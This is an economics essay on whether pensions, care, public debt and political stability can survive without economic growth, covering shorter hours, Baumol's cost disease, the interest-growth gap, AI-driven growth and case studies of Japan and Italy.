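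Estimates of how unemployment moves with output in one country don't carry over well to others. *Cyclical asymmetries and spatial dependence in Okun's Law*, by Maridueña-Larrea and Martín-Román, covers 163 countries from 1992 to 2023 and finds the expected relationship in most of them, but its strength varies greatly. Past years of zero growth were also mostly recessions, when falling sales took firms by surprise. Firms that had expected flat sales for years would have less reason to lay off workers suddenly.

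### Shorter hours

Jackson and Victor's 2011 article gives two ways out of the productivity trap: shortening working hours, and moving workers into jobs where productivity rises slowly. Their simulation of the British economy combined the two to keep employment high while cutting carbon emissions deeply. Kallis and colleagues report similar results from newer models of Canada and France. Such simulations, though, rely on the modellers' assumptions about how firms would respond to shorter hours.

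The best evidence on how real firms respond comes from *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022). It covers five European countries that shortened the standard working week, the number of hours after which overtime rates apply.

| Country | In force | Standard week | Employees affected | Help for employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1997–98 | 44 to 40 hours | Over 60 percent | None |
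| Italy | 1998 | 48 to 40 hours | 18 percent | None |
| France | 2000 | 39 to 35 hours | 80 percent | Lower social security contributions |
| Belgium | 2002 | 40 to 38 hours | 33 percent | Lower social security contributions |
| Slovenia | 2003 | 42 to 40 hours | 21 percent | None |

Monthly pay stayed the same in every country except Italy, where the law made no specific provision for pay. Batut and colleagues compared industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with less affected industries in the same country, before and after each reform. They used data from 18 countries without such reforms to help account for general trends in each industry.

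In the more affected industries, hours per worker fell 1.3 percent relative to the others. If employers had hired enough people to replace the lost hours, employment would have risen by 1.3 percent, but employment fell by about 2.5 percent. That fall could be due to chance, but the data rule out a 1.3 percent rise. Total hours worked fell by about 4 percent.

Some earlier studies found job gains in Portugal and France, while others found losses in Germany and Japan. The researchers who found gains in France attributed them to the cuts in employers' contributions. Batut and colleagues' design is more convincing than that of a single-country study, but it can't detect effects that spread across an economy, such as a general rise in spending.

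Their results are strong evidence against cutting hours to create new jobs, but weaker evidence about the productivity trap, where the aim is to save existing jobs. When France went from 39 to 35 hours at the same monthly pay, hourly pay had to rise by about 11 percent. At 1.5 percent growth a year, productivity takes more than seven years to rise that much. If the week shortened only as fast as productivity rose, each worker would produce as much per week as before for the same pay, so labour costs per unit of output would not rise.

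Firms might still prefer layoffs because some costs depend on the number of workers. Suppose a firm with 100 workers spends $10,000 a year on each of them for insurance, training and administration. After ten years of 1.5 percent productivity growth, it can produce the same output with 100 people working 34.5 hours a week or 86 people working 40. The wage bill is the same, but the firm saves $140,000 a year by employing fewer people. Health insurance is one such cost for American employers, and it was rising 6.4 percent a year in late 2026, according to an economist quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). A shorter standard week can also make it cheaper to pay existing staff for overtime than to hire someone new.

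Differences in skill also make work hard to share. An unemployed shop assistant can't take over the hours that a surgeon gives up. Crafts finds that by 2014 highly educated British men did slightly more paid work a day than men with little education, whereas in 1974 they did less. Many of the hours freed by a shorter week would therefore come from people who are hard to replace.

Recent trials of a four-day week reveal little about whether shorter hours would spread work among more people. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes the usual model as "100–80–100", in which staff do all their previous work in 80 percent of the time for full pay. This requires a 25 percent rise in hourly productivity, so the firm has no reason to hire anyone. Employees do seem to benefit. In *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review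 of shorter hours at full pay, all 11 evaluations that measured work–life balance found significant improvements, as did 9 of 11 for mental health and 7 of 12 for general health. But firms that volunteer for a trial may be those that expect it to go well, and a column for CEPR, a network of economists, expresses doubt that such trials can settle the wider effects.

### Moving workers into care

Productivity rises slowly in care, teaching and the performing arts because the worker's time is a large part of what people pay for. If enough workers move into these jobs, average productivity can stay constant even while factories become more efficient, and nobody has to work shorter hours.

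This changes what the economy produces. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly between factories and care. A factory worker produces $120,000 a year and a care worker $80,000. Factory productivity grows 2.5 percent a year and care productivity doesn't grow, so average productivity initially rises 1.5 percent a year. To keep total output and employment constant for ten years, almost half the factory workers have to move to care.

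| At constant prices | Start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 50 | 27 |
| Factory output | $6.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Care workers | 50 | 73 |
| Care output | $4.0 million | $5.8 million |
| Total output | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |

People in this economy have 30 percent fewer goods and 46 percent more care. If they kept buying as many goods as before, only 11 workers would be free to move into care, and total output would rise by about 9 percent over the decade. Moving workers into care without giving up any goods is therefore a form of slow growth.

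Health care is already an important source of new jobs. Carbonaro reports that American health care added 17,000 jobs in November 2026, when the economy as a whole lost 6,000, and had added an average of 30,000 a month over the previous year. Many people who lose factory or office jobs would need retraining for this work, and some would not want to do it.

Care also becomes more expensive relative to goods, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If factory wages rise with factory productivity, they go up 28 percent over the ten years in the example. Care providers have to offer similar increases to keep their staff, but their workers don't produce any more than before, so the price of care rises 28 percent relative to goods. *Productivity growth in Europe*, a January 2026 paper, found some evidence of this pattern in European prices.

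In *Towards a Model of Baumol's Cost Disease in a Postgrowth Economy*, Jackson, Gallant and Mair (2023) added this effect to the model that Jackson and Victor used to test whether interest requires growth. They warn that it can lead to low pay for care workers and thin profits for their employers. If care workers' wages are to keep up with wages elsewhere, someone has to pay more for care. The government often pays for health and education, and in a flat economy it would have to find the extra money without any growth in total income.

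## Public debt, pensions and care without growth

If national income stayed flat, a government would have to service its old debts as well as pay for more care. Many rich countries owe about as much as they produce in a year, and they borrowed the money expecting to grow.

### How large a surplus the debt requires

Economists usually measure public debt as a share of GDP, because GDP roughly shows how much a government can tax. Interest raises this ratio and growth lowers it. The ratio also depends on the primary balance, which is revenue minus all spending except interest. If *d* is last year's debt ratio, *r* the average interest rate on the debt, *g* the growth rate of GDP and *s* the primary surplus as a share of GDP, then:

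new debt ratio = *d* × (1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*) − *s*

Setting the new ratio equal to the old one gives the surplus that keeps it constant:

*s* = *d* × (*r* − *g*) / (1 + *g*)

At ordinary growth rates, 1 + *g* is close to 1, so the surplus is about (*r* − *g*) × *d*, where *r* − *g* is the interest-growth gap. The result is nearly the same whether both rates are nominal or both are real, because inflation cancels out.

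A country with debt of 100 percent of GDP and an interest rate of 2 percent needs no primary surplus to keep its debt ratio stable if its economy grows 2 percent a year. At zero growth, it needs a primary surplus of 2 percent of GDP every year, or 4 percent if its debt is twice as large. If it only balances its primary budget at zero growth, its debt will rise from 100 to 122 percent of GDP after ten years and 181 percent after thirty.

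The surplus moves money from taxpayers to bondholders. If bondholders spend their interest, total demand need not fall, and the burden lies in how income is distributed. If they save it, the surplus reduces total demand, and a government that keeps cutting spending to meet its target risks the downward spiral that austerity caused in Jackson and Victor's model.

Growing countries have not always had interest rates below their growth rates. *Interest Rates, Growth and Public Debt Sustainability* (Clavères, 2023), a paper for the French Treasury, compares ten-year interest rates with nominal growth. In France, the interest rate was below the growth rate in 93 percent of years from 1950 to 1979, 5 percent from 1980 to 1999, and about half since then.

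Slower growth has not always widened the gap either. Between 1998–2007 and 2010–2019, average nominal growth in the four largest euro-area economies fell from 4.1 to 2.5 percent, while the average interest rate on their public debt fell from 4.9 to 2.3 percent, so the gap went from 0.8 points to slightly below zero. Clavères attributes this partly to a worldwide excess of saving, which a country can't count on. But the change makes it pessimistic to assume that *r* stays at 2 percent while growth drops to zero.

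Reducing debt is harder than keeping it constant. Clavères finds that advanced countries that lowered their debt ratios typically had both a negative gap and a primary surplus. The OECD (2025) found that favourable economic conditions lowered debt ratios more than spending cuts or tax rises did. A country without growth would have to rely mainly on primary surpluses.

### Cheap money as an alternative to austerity

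*Public debt and the post-growth challenge* (Jackson and Jackson, 2025) describes the choice between cutting deficits and letting the debt ratio spiral. The paper estimates how large a fiscal or monetary response would be needed to stabilise debt in several post-growth scenarios. It concludes that stabilising debt will be difficult at any growth rate, but that more "flexible" fiscal and monetary policy would make it easier to meet social and environmental goals too.

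The debt rule shows how large the response must be in, for example, a flat economy with debt of 100 percent of GDP, a real interest rate of 2 percent and a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP. Stabilising the debt through the budget alone requires a primary surplus of 2 percent of GDP, an improvement of 5 percent of GDP. Stabilising it through interest rates alone requires the real rate to fall to −3 percent, for example with 2 percent nominal interest and 5 percent inflation.

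Clavères attributes the low interest rates of 1950 to 1979 partly to "financial repression", in which governments limited deposit rates and the movement of money abroad, leaving savers with few alternatives to government bonds. A central bank can also buy government bonds with money it creates. This saves the government less than it seems to, because the sellers' banks end up with deposits at the central bank, on which it normally pays interest. If it stops paying that interest, the policy works like a tax on banks.

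*Beyond the Debt Controversy*, by Jackson, Jackson and van Lerven, describes the more radical view, known as functional finance, that a government with its own currency can never run out of money, so the size of its debt matters little. The premise is correct, but if such a government spends more than the economy can produce, prices rise, and in a flat economy production doesn't grow to meet the extra demand. In an earlier briefing, Jackson and Jackson accept that concerns about the monetary and distributional effects of creating money are legitimate.

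Critics worry most about inflation. The Martens Centre's *Growth or Bust* (2026), from the think tank of Europe's main centre-right party, discusses fiscal dominance, in which a central bank sets policy to suit the government's need for finance. Fiscal dominance can keep inflation a few percentage points higher for years without leading to hyperinflation. A related objection is that lenders who expect inflation will demand higher interest, which widens the gap that the policy was supposed to close. The IMF's *Controlled inflation* (2026) cautions that governments and central banks may be unable to cooperate successfully when debt is already high.

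These objections are strong against using negative real rates to pay for deficits permanently, but weaker against temporary support in a crisis. The BIS, a bank for central banks, accepts such support if it is "temporary, targeted and reversible". The IMF's *Testing Debt Limits* (2026) even allows for some above-target inflation while a government adjusts, though it finds few attractive ways to reduce debt.

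An ordinary budget surplus might be enough to stabilise public debt. Darvas, Huertas and colleagues calculate in *What Will It Take to Stabilise Debt in Advanced Countries?* that the required primary surpluses are generally well below 3 percent of GDP, and countries have run surpluses of that size before. France, Britain and the United States would still need very large adjustments because they start with large deficits. These estimates assume continued growth, so zero growth would probably make stabilising debt harder.

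### Funded pensions and the same gap

The share of pay that workers must save for a funded pension depends on how far investment returns exceed wage growth. The table shows this share for someone who earns the average wage, saves over 40 years of work and then receives half the average wage for 20 years of retirement. The pension rises with wages.

| Real wage growth | Real return on savings | Share of pay to save |
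|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3 percent | 18.6 percent |
| 0 percent | 3 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 0 percent | 1 percent | 18.5 percent |
| 0 percent | 0 percent | 25.0 percent |

If returns fall by as much as wage growth does, the end of growth makes almost no difference to the cost of saving for a pension. If returns stay at 3 percent, saving becomes much cheaper, because the pension no longer has to keep up with rising wages.

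The gap affects pension savers and governments in opposite ways. A government that held real returns at zero to protect its budget would force savers to put aside 25 percent of their pay. Pension funds own shares as well as bonds, which would reduce the effect, but cheap public debt would still shift part of the cost of an ageing population onto people saving for retirement.

Growth also helps governments limit pension costs without announcing a cut. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that American Social Security raises retirees' benefits in line with prices rather than wages. If wages grow 2 percent a year after inflation, a pension that starts at half the average wage is worth about a third of the average wage after 20 years. If real wages did not grow, it would still be worth half, and politicians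 would have to cut pensions openly to save as much.

### Health and social care

Leoni and Corlet Walker identify four reasons why health systems come to depend on growth: growing needs, rising labour costs, expensive new technology and profit extraction by private companies.

Ageing combines the first two. A country that spends 10 percent of GDP on care and needs 1.5 percent more hours of it each year will need 35 percent more hours after 20 years. If carers' pay keeps up with GDP, care will then take about 13.5 percent of GDP whether or not the economy has grown. With 2 percent annual growth, the amount left for everything else will be over 40 percent larger than at the start, while without growth it will be about 4 percent smaller.

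Weak growth in Britain since the financial crisis has held down both tax receipts and public sector pay. The Resolution Foundation's *The great escape* (2026) estimates that it has left receipts about £450 billion a year below their earlier path. Because public sector pay follows private pay, the real value of public employees' pay and pensions rose by only 0.8 percent annually from 2007 to 2025. Had the earlier trend continued, the average public employee would be £35,000 a year better off. Comparing the lost revenue with the old spending plans would therefore overstate the damage to the budget, although staff bore much of the cost.

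New drugs and equipment also raise costs, but a government can decide which ones to buy and bargain over the price. Leoni and Corlet Walker recommend tighter control of these costs and of private profits.

*Growth dependency in the welfare state* (Corlet Walker, Druckman and Jackson, 2024) finds a similar problem in British social care. It identifies one cause of growth dependence as the pursuit of "economic rents", which are profits beyond what is needed to keep a service running. Debt and long leases can turn these profits into fixed costs. Southern Cross, then Britain's largest care-home operator, had sold its homes and leased them back at rents that rose every year. When its fees from local councils stopped keeping pace, it could not pay the rent and collapsed in 2011, with about 31,000 residents in its care. Other operators took over the homes. The need for growing revenue came from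 the company's finances rather than from the work of looking after old people.

Unemployment would make all of this worse, because people without jobs pay less tax and need more support. *The growth-independent welfare state* (Wiman, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) lists unemployment as one of three main sources of growth dependence in welfare states, along with low revenue and poor pension fund returns. A country that kept people in work by shortening their hours would avoid most of the extra benefit payments.

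### Four countries and a model of Britain

Leoni and Corlet Walker compared health care and pensions in Britain, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands, and interviewed 26 experts. They found that no health system was more resilient than the others in every respect. In all four countries, dependence on growth was already causing harm even though their economies were growing, as staff faced pay freezes and shortages and patients went untreated or paid more themselves. Italy had some of the worst social and economic indicators of the four but the highest life expectancy, so good health does not simply follow from high income.

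The differences between pension systems were clearer. Leoni and Corlet Walker judged them by five criteria, including financial viability, fairness and whether they meet people's needs. Finland and the Netherlands did best. Italy's pensions were generous but financially fragile, and Britain's were very unequal. Finland and the Netherlands both combine pay-as-you-go and funded pensions, so the choice between these two types probably matters less than how a country designs and governs them.

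They also used a stock-flow consistent model to simulate five ways Britain might move to a post-growth economy. Without reforms, pension and health spending rose sharply as a share of GDP, and public debt became unsustainable even with substantial tax increases. With reforms to both pensions and health care, debt stayed relatively low and the country still had more real health care than in 2025.

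GDP shrinks in these simulations, which is harder on public finances than zero growth, so the debt problem might be milder in a stationary state. Some people would also lose from the reforms, which include raising pensions more slowly and reducing unnecessary medical treatment. It is difficult to cut unnecessary treatment without also withholding some that is useful. In *Making healthcare and pensions growth-resilient*, a summary of the same research, Corlet Walker and Leoni (2026) suggest limiting very high pensions. They argue that inequality makes growth seem necessary because growth lets governments avoid redistribution. The model suggests that a government could keep its welfare state solvent without growth, but voters would have to accept how the losses are distributed.

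### What fast growth would do to interest rates

If AI made output grow rapidly, old debts would shrink relative to income. With 3 percent interest, 15 percent growth and a balanced primary budget, public debt would fall from 100 percent of GDP to about 90 percent in one year (100 × 1.03 / 1.15).

This would continue only while the interest rate stayed low. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms that expect high profits want to borrow more, so faster growth should push interest rates up. The standard formula, called the Ramsey rule, describes the saver's side:

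*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *ρ* (rho) measures impatience. A *ρ* of 1 percent means that, even if their income stays constant, people will give up something now only if they get at least 1 percent more of it next year. *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. *θ* (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *θ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they place on an extra dollar, and if *θ* is 2, it reduces that value to a quarter.

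If GDP grows at the same rate as consumption per person, subtracting *g* from both sides gives the interest-growth gap:

*r* − *g* = *ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*g*

With *ρ* at 1 percent, the gap in percentage points is:

| *θ* | No growth | 2 percent growth | 15 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −6.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 16 |

Growth helps a government with its debt only if *θ* is below 1. If *θ* is 2, stabilising a debt of 100 percent of GDP would eventually require a primary surplus of about 14 percent of GDP with 15 percent growth, but only 1 percent with zero growth. By this formula, public debt could be easier to sustain without growth than with it. That advantage would be smaller in a country with a shrinking population, because its total GDP grows more slowly than consumption per person.

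Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, report that economists usually choose values equivalent to a *θ* between 0.5 and 5. With *θ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1 percent, growth of 30 percent a year would mean a real interest rate of 31 percent. A risk that AI will kill everyone would also raise interest rates, since people would have less reason to save for a future they might not see, and a government would then pay more interest without any extra growth.

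Governments would still benefit temporarily from their existing debt. Suppose a country has debt of 100 percent of GDP at 3 percent interest, and a seventh of it falls due each year. Growth then jumps unexpectedly to 15 percent, new borrowing costs 16 percent, and the primary budget stays balanced. The debt ratio falls to about 70 percent over seven years, then slowly starts to rise. If investors expect the boom, interest rates will rise before output does, and the debt ratio may rise before it falls.

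### Whether interest rates are already responding

Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates were followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They also used forecasts from 89 countries. These data cover ordinary growth, so applying the relationship to 15 percent growth is a large extrapolation. The formula can also fail if AI makes future incomes much more uncertain, because people then save more as a precaution, or if new products keep extra spending valuable even to very rich people.

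In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year US real interest rate at 2.75 percent. That was the highest in over 20 years but far below what investors would demand if they expected explosive growth soon.

American interest rates have tended to fall after news of AI advances. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most when forecasters took the release as a sign of faster AI progress.

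The fall in Treasury yields around AI events could mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption, or that they think an extreme outcome is less likely. It could also mean that AI profits go to wealthy people who save a lot, or that investors expect higher tax revenue to make government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours this last explanation, because expected inflation fell along with yields around 17 AI events. Andrews and Farboodi think their data can't settle the question.

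Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca that shows how far interest rates might depart from the Ramsey rule. In the model, which allows for differences between households, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Governments could then reduce their debts very easily, but people without shares would miss most of the gains.

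Central bankers also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will lower inflation and allow lower rates. Estimates of the natural rate have risen about one percentage point since 2020, but Christensen and Rudebusch found that they fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total around AI releases, so AI news can't explain the rise. The evidence so far favours a small fall in government borrowing costs, but it comes from a period when AI had not yet produced exceptional growth.

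### Estimates for public debt

Most published estimates of AI's effect on public debt assume modest gains. Under current American law, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues calculated how this would change if AI improved productivity faster than the CBO expects. They use total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both labour and capital. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, compare the results:

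| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 175 percent of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 percent |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126 percent |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 percent |

Debt falls more when the richest fifth receive the gains, because they pay higher tax rates. But doubling the productivity gain does not reduce debt further if the whole gain goes to capital income, which Dynan and colleagues estimate is taxed over 40 percent less than income in general.

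Even the first improvement is uncertain. Of the 39 points, 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP, mainly because benefits and departmental budgets lag behind incomes. In the past, Congress has kept much of this spending roughly constant as a share of GDP, and if it did so again, much of the gain would disappear. Dynan and colleagues also assume that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

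Other forecasts agree that AI would help without solving the problem. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that an exceptional productivity boom could cut the yearly deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP. But longer lives, lost jobs, lower taxes on capital income, higher interest rates and an AI arms race could offset more than half of that gain. *AI Boom Won't Magically Fix the Debt Problem Facing Major Economies* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) reports OECD modelling which suggests that AI could leave member countries' debt about 10 percentage points of GDP lower by the mid-2030s than it would otherwise be, though debt would still climb to around 150 percent of GDP.

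Helping displaced workers would also cost money. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale in which American debt levelled off as a share of GDP only when productivity grew strongly without mass unemployment.

None of these forecasts comes close to 15 percent growth. At that rate, the source of tax revenue would matter even more. An economy might produce 100, pay 60 of it in wages, and tax wages at 35 percent and capital income at 16 percent, which would raise 27.4. If output doubled in five years while wages fell to 40, tax revenue would rise to 39.6 but fall as a share of GDP. Pay-as-you-go pension contributions would fall by a third, though the government could make up the difference from other taxes.

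## Whether political peace depends on growth

Most ways of making pensions, care and public debt work without growth leave some people worse off, and they can vote, strike or riot in response. Many economists and politicians therefore think that growth keeps democracies peaceful, because it lets some people gain without others losing.

### Dividing a fixed income

Suppose the poorest fifth of households receive 5 percent of national income, and a government wants to raise their share to 8 percent over ten years. If total income stays at 100, everyone else's income must fall from 95 to 92, a loss of about 3 percent. If total income grows 2 percent a year, it reaches about 122, and everyone else's income rises from 95 to about 112, a gain of 18 percent, even though they give up the same share of national income.

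Some critics of growth accept this argument. The sociologist Éric Pineault thinks rich economies must use less energy and material, but in *The Post-Growth Condition* (Global Dialogue, 2019) he argues that growth makes class conflict manageable because wages and profits can rise together. He expects workers, firms and governments to fight over their shares when growth slows. Firms can protect their profits for a while by squeezing wages, so organised workers may demand growth more insistently than their employers do.

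The arithmetic shows only that growth can allow a settlement in which no one loses. An economy can grow while most people get poorer, if a minority take more than the whole gain. Growth also can't create more of some things that people compete for, such as political office or social rank.

### Friedman's argument

The best-known defence of growth on political grounds is *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), a book by the American economist Benjamin Friedman. In a lecture based on the book, *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, Friedman (2006) argues that when living standards rise for most people, a society tends to become more tolerant, democratic, generous to the poor and open to talent. When living standards stagnate, he says, this progress stops and often reverses.

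In Friedman's explanation, people judge their income by comparing it with what they or their families had in the past and with what people around them have. There is plenty of evidence that people make both comparisons. Friedman then assumes that people who are doing better than in the past care less about doing better than their neighbours. Growth allows almost everyone to do better than in the past, but not everyone can do better than their neighbours. People in a growing economy therefore have less reason to resist when immigrants or minorities start to catch up with them.

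Friedman acknowledges that the substitution is an assumption, and his argument depends on it. If getting richer made people more eager to outdo their neighbours, growth would make rivalry worse.

The theory is about the incomes of the majority, which can fall while GDP rises. American GDP grew 2.6 percent a year in the five years to 2004, but the median income failed to keep up with prices in each of those years. Friedman warned that intolerance might follow if this continued.

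Much of the historical evidence in the lecture concerns American attitudes to immigrants. Mobs attacked immigrants in the 1850s, campaigns against them returned in the 1880s and 1890s, and in 1924 Congress passed the most discriminatory immigration law the country had ever had. Americans were more welcoming in the early 1900s and after the Second World War. Friedman links the hostile periods to stagnation and the welcoming ones to prosperity, but he doesn't claim that the economy explains every swing. South Korea is the main foreign example. Its income per person was very low in the early 1960s and rose to about a third of the American level over the next 25 years or so. After some delay, its military dictatorship gave way to a democracy.

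Other cases fit less well. The 1924 law came during a boom, although farm incomes had collapsed a few years earlier. Friedman's book treats the Great Depression as the great exception in American history, because it led to Social Security and unemployment insurance instead of a retreat from democracy. In Germany, the same depression helped bring the Nazis to power. Friedman also expected China to become significantly more liberal and democratic within his audience's lifetimes if its incomes kept rising. Chinese income per person has more than tripled since then, but the Communist Party has tightened its control, and in 2018 China abolished presidential term limits.

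Wilkinson admires the scholarship of Friedman's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* but criticises its "theoretical fragility" in a review of the same title. That seems fair. Friedman's mechanism is plausible, but there are so many historical episodes of growth and stagnation that a careful scholar could compile a respectable list of examples for either side.

### Zero-sum thinking

Surveys can test part of the argument more systematically. Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person's or group's gain is usually another's loss. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked about 20,400 Americans how far they agreed with four zero-sum statements, about ethnic groups, non-citizens, international trade and income classes. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, which had an average of 0.51 and a standard deviation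 (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 0.21.

They also asked people to rate the income of their current household, and of the households in which they, their parents and their grandparents grew up, on a five-step scale from far below average to far above. Each step people had climbed since childhood was associated with an index 0.022 lower, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Among people with the same relative income today, the difference was 0.044 per step.

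This scale measures a family's rank, so people could still move up in an economy without growth, though others would have to move down. Chinoy and colleagues also found that moving up was associated with less zero-sum thinking, while moving down was not clearly associated with more. If moving up causes people to think in less zero-sum terms, an economy without growth in which families often changed ranks would have less zero-sum thinking than one in which everyone kept their parents' rank.

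The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries whether wealth can grow for everyone or whether people can only get rich at others' expense. Researchers compared 91,029 people's answers with the growth of GDP per person in their country during their first 20 years. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for a stronger belief that people can only get rich at others' expense. Each extra percentage point of yearly growth went with a score 0.0037 lower, so someone who grew up with no growth instead of 2 percent would score less than 0.01 higher. This relationship is tiny, though very unlikely to be due to chance. A single survey question is a crude measure, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

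The comparison can't prove that growth changes beliefs, because a war or a change of government could affect both a country's growth and what its children come to believe. But it adjusts for age and year of birth and looks at people within the same country. That makes it better evidence than the fact that younger Americans, who grew up when the incomes of the poorer half were rising slowly, think in more zero-sum terms than older ones.

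The political effects of zero-sum thinking also differ from what Friedman would predict. Americans with more zero-sum views wanted tighter limits on immigration, but they were also more likely to support universal health care, affirmative action and redistribution from rich to poor. Moving from the bottom of the zero-sum index to the top was associated with a rise of 0.13 to 0.20 in support for redistribution, depending on income, on a 0-to-1 scale. Opposition to immigration rose by about 0.17 on a similar scale.

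If slow growth makes people think in more zero-sum terms, it may make them less welcoming to foreigners and more willing to tax the rich. That willingness would help a government that had to pay for pensions and care out of a fixed national income. The survey measured opinions about policy, so it can't show whether zero-sum thinking leads to violence or the collapse of democratic rules.

### Japan and Italy

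Japan and Italy had the slowest growth in the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, between 1991 and 2019. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) shows that the two countries differ much more when output is divided by the number of people aged 15 to 64. The gap between them is widest after the financial crisis. The Cato Institute's *Different GDP Measures Help Answer Different Questions* reports figures for that period from an earlier version of the paper.

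| | Japan | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth per year, 1991–2019 | 0.83 percent | 0.70 percent |
| Growth per person | 0.76 percent | 0.52 percent |
| Growth per working-age adult | 1.39 percent | 0.79 percent |
| Growth per working-age adult, 2008–2019 | 1.5 percent | −0.1 percent |
| Highest yearly unemployment rate | About 5 percent | About 13 percent |
| Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24, 2014 | About 6 percent | About 43 percent |
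| Public debt, 2022 | Over 260 percent of GDP | About 140 percent of GDP |

Japan's total growth was low mainly because its working-age population shrank by about 14 percent. From 1998, its output per working-age adult grew slightly faster than America's.

Japan also avoided the productivity trap. Its output per hour grew 1.26 percent a year, faster than its total output, but hours per worker fell about 0.6 percent a year, and the number of people in work rose slightly. Some of this was luck, since a country with a growing workforce would have needed a larger cut in hours to keep everyone employed. Horii (2023) reports in *A New Relationship Between Economic Growth and Government Debt Sustainability* that Japanese builders, transport firms and care homes were short of staff in 2023.

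By then the Japanese government had run a primary deficit for 30 straight years. It could do so because the interest rate on its debt and nominal GDP growth both averaged around zero, which kept the gap between them small. Politics was also calm. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed since 1955, lost power only in 1993–94 and 2009–12, both times without violence. Prime ministers changed often, but always under the same constitution.

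Italy kept pace with the other large rich countries until the mid-2000s, though near the bottom of the group. It fell behind after the financial crisis, and in 2019 its output was still below its pre-crisis level. Its public debt rose from about 104 percent of GDP in 2007 to about 134 percent in 2019. In the 2018 election, half the voters chose the Five Star Movement or the League, two parties that had campaigned against the political establishment and then governed together. The Brothers of Italy, a right-wing party, rose from 4 percent of the vote in 2018 to 26 percent in 2022 and led the next government.

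Stagnation may not explain these upheavals, because Italy's party system had already collapsed once after decades of enormous income growth. The Christian Democrats, who had taken part in every government since the war, dissolved in 1994 after magistrates exposed widespread bribery. The political order also survived the later upheavals, with every government taking office by constitutional means.

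Jobs explain why Italy had more trouble than Japan better than total growth does, because the two countries grew at nearly the same rate. In 2014, the youth unemployment rate was about seven times as high in Italy as in Japan. Their governments also had different powers. Japan borrowed in its own currency, and its central bank kept interest rates close to zero. Italy had adopted the euro, and when investors lost confidence in 2011, the interest rate on its ten-year bonds rose above 7 percent. The government then raised taxes and the pension age during a recession, which is similar to the policy that made Jackson and Victor's model economy collapse.

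Japan is some evidence that a rich democracy can stay calm for decades while most workers' pay stagnates, provided that they have work. Average real wages there barely rose, partly because more people took part-time jobs. Friedman might reply that Japan is no real exception because its output per working-age adult kept rising, but that measure overstates how much better off Japanese workers felt.

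Neither country planned for zero growth. Horii reports that Japanese governments said for two decades that they could not repair the public finances without growth, and Italian governments also counted on growth to reduce their debts. Some of Italy's difficulties may therefore have arisen because its institutions relied on growth that didn't happen. Japan's record does not prove that stability is possible without growth, since it depended on very low interest rates and continual borrowing. Both economies also grew over the period as a whole, so they are tests of slow growth, although Italy after 2008 comes close to a test of zero growth.

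### Growth without higher wages in industrial Britain

In early nineteenth-century Britain, output grew but many workers saw little benefit. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*, and estimated that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage rose 123 percent.

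Allen thinks the same process caused both the pause and its end. New machines made investment more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved and invested part of these profits. Wages began to keep pace with output only after capitalists had built up enough capital to make full use of the new technology. During the pause, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about half, and capital's share doubled.

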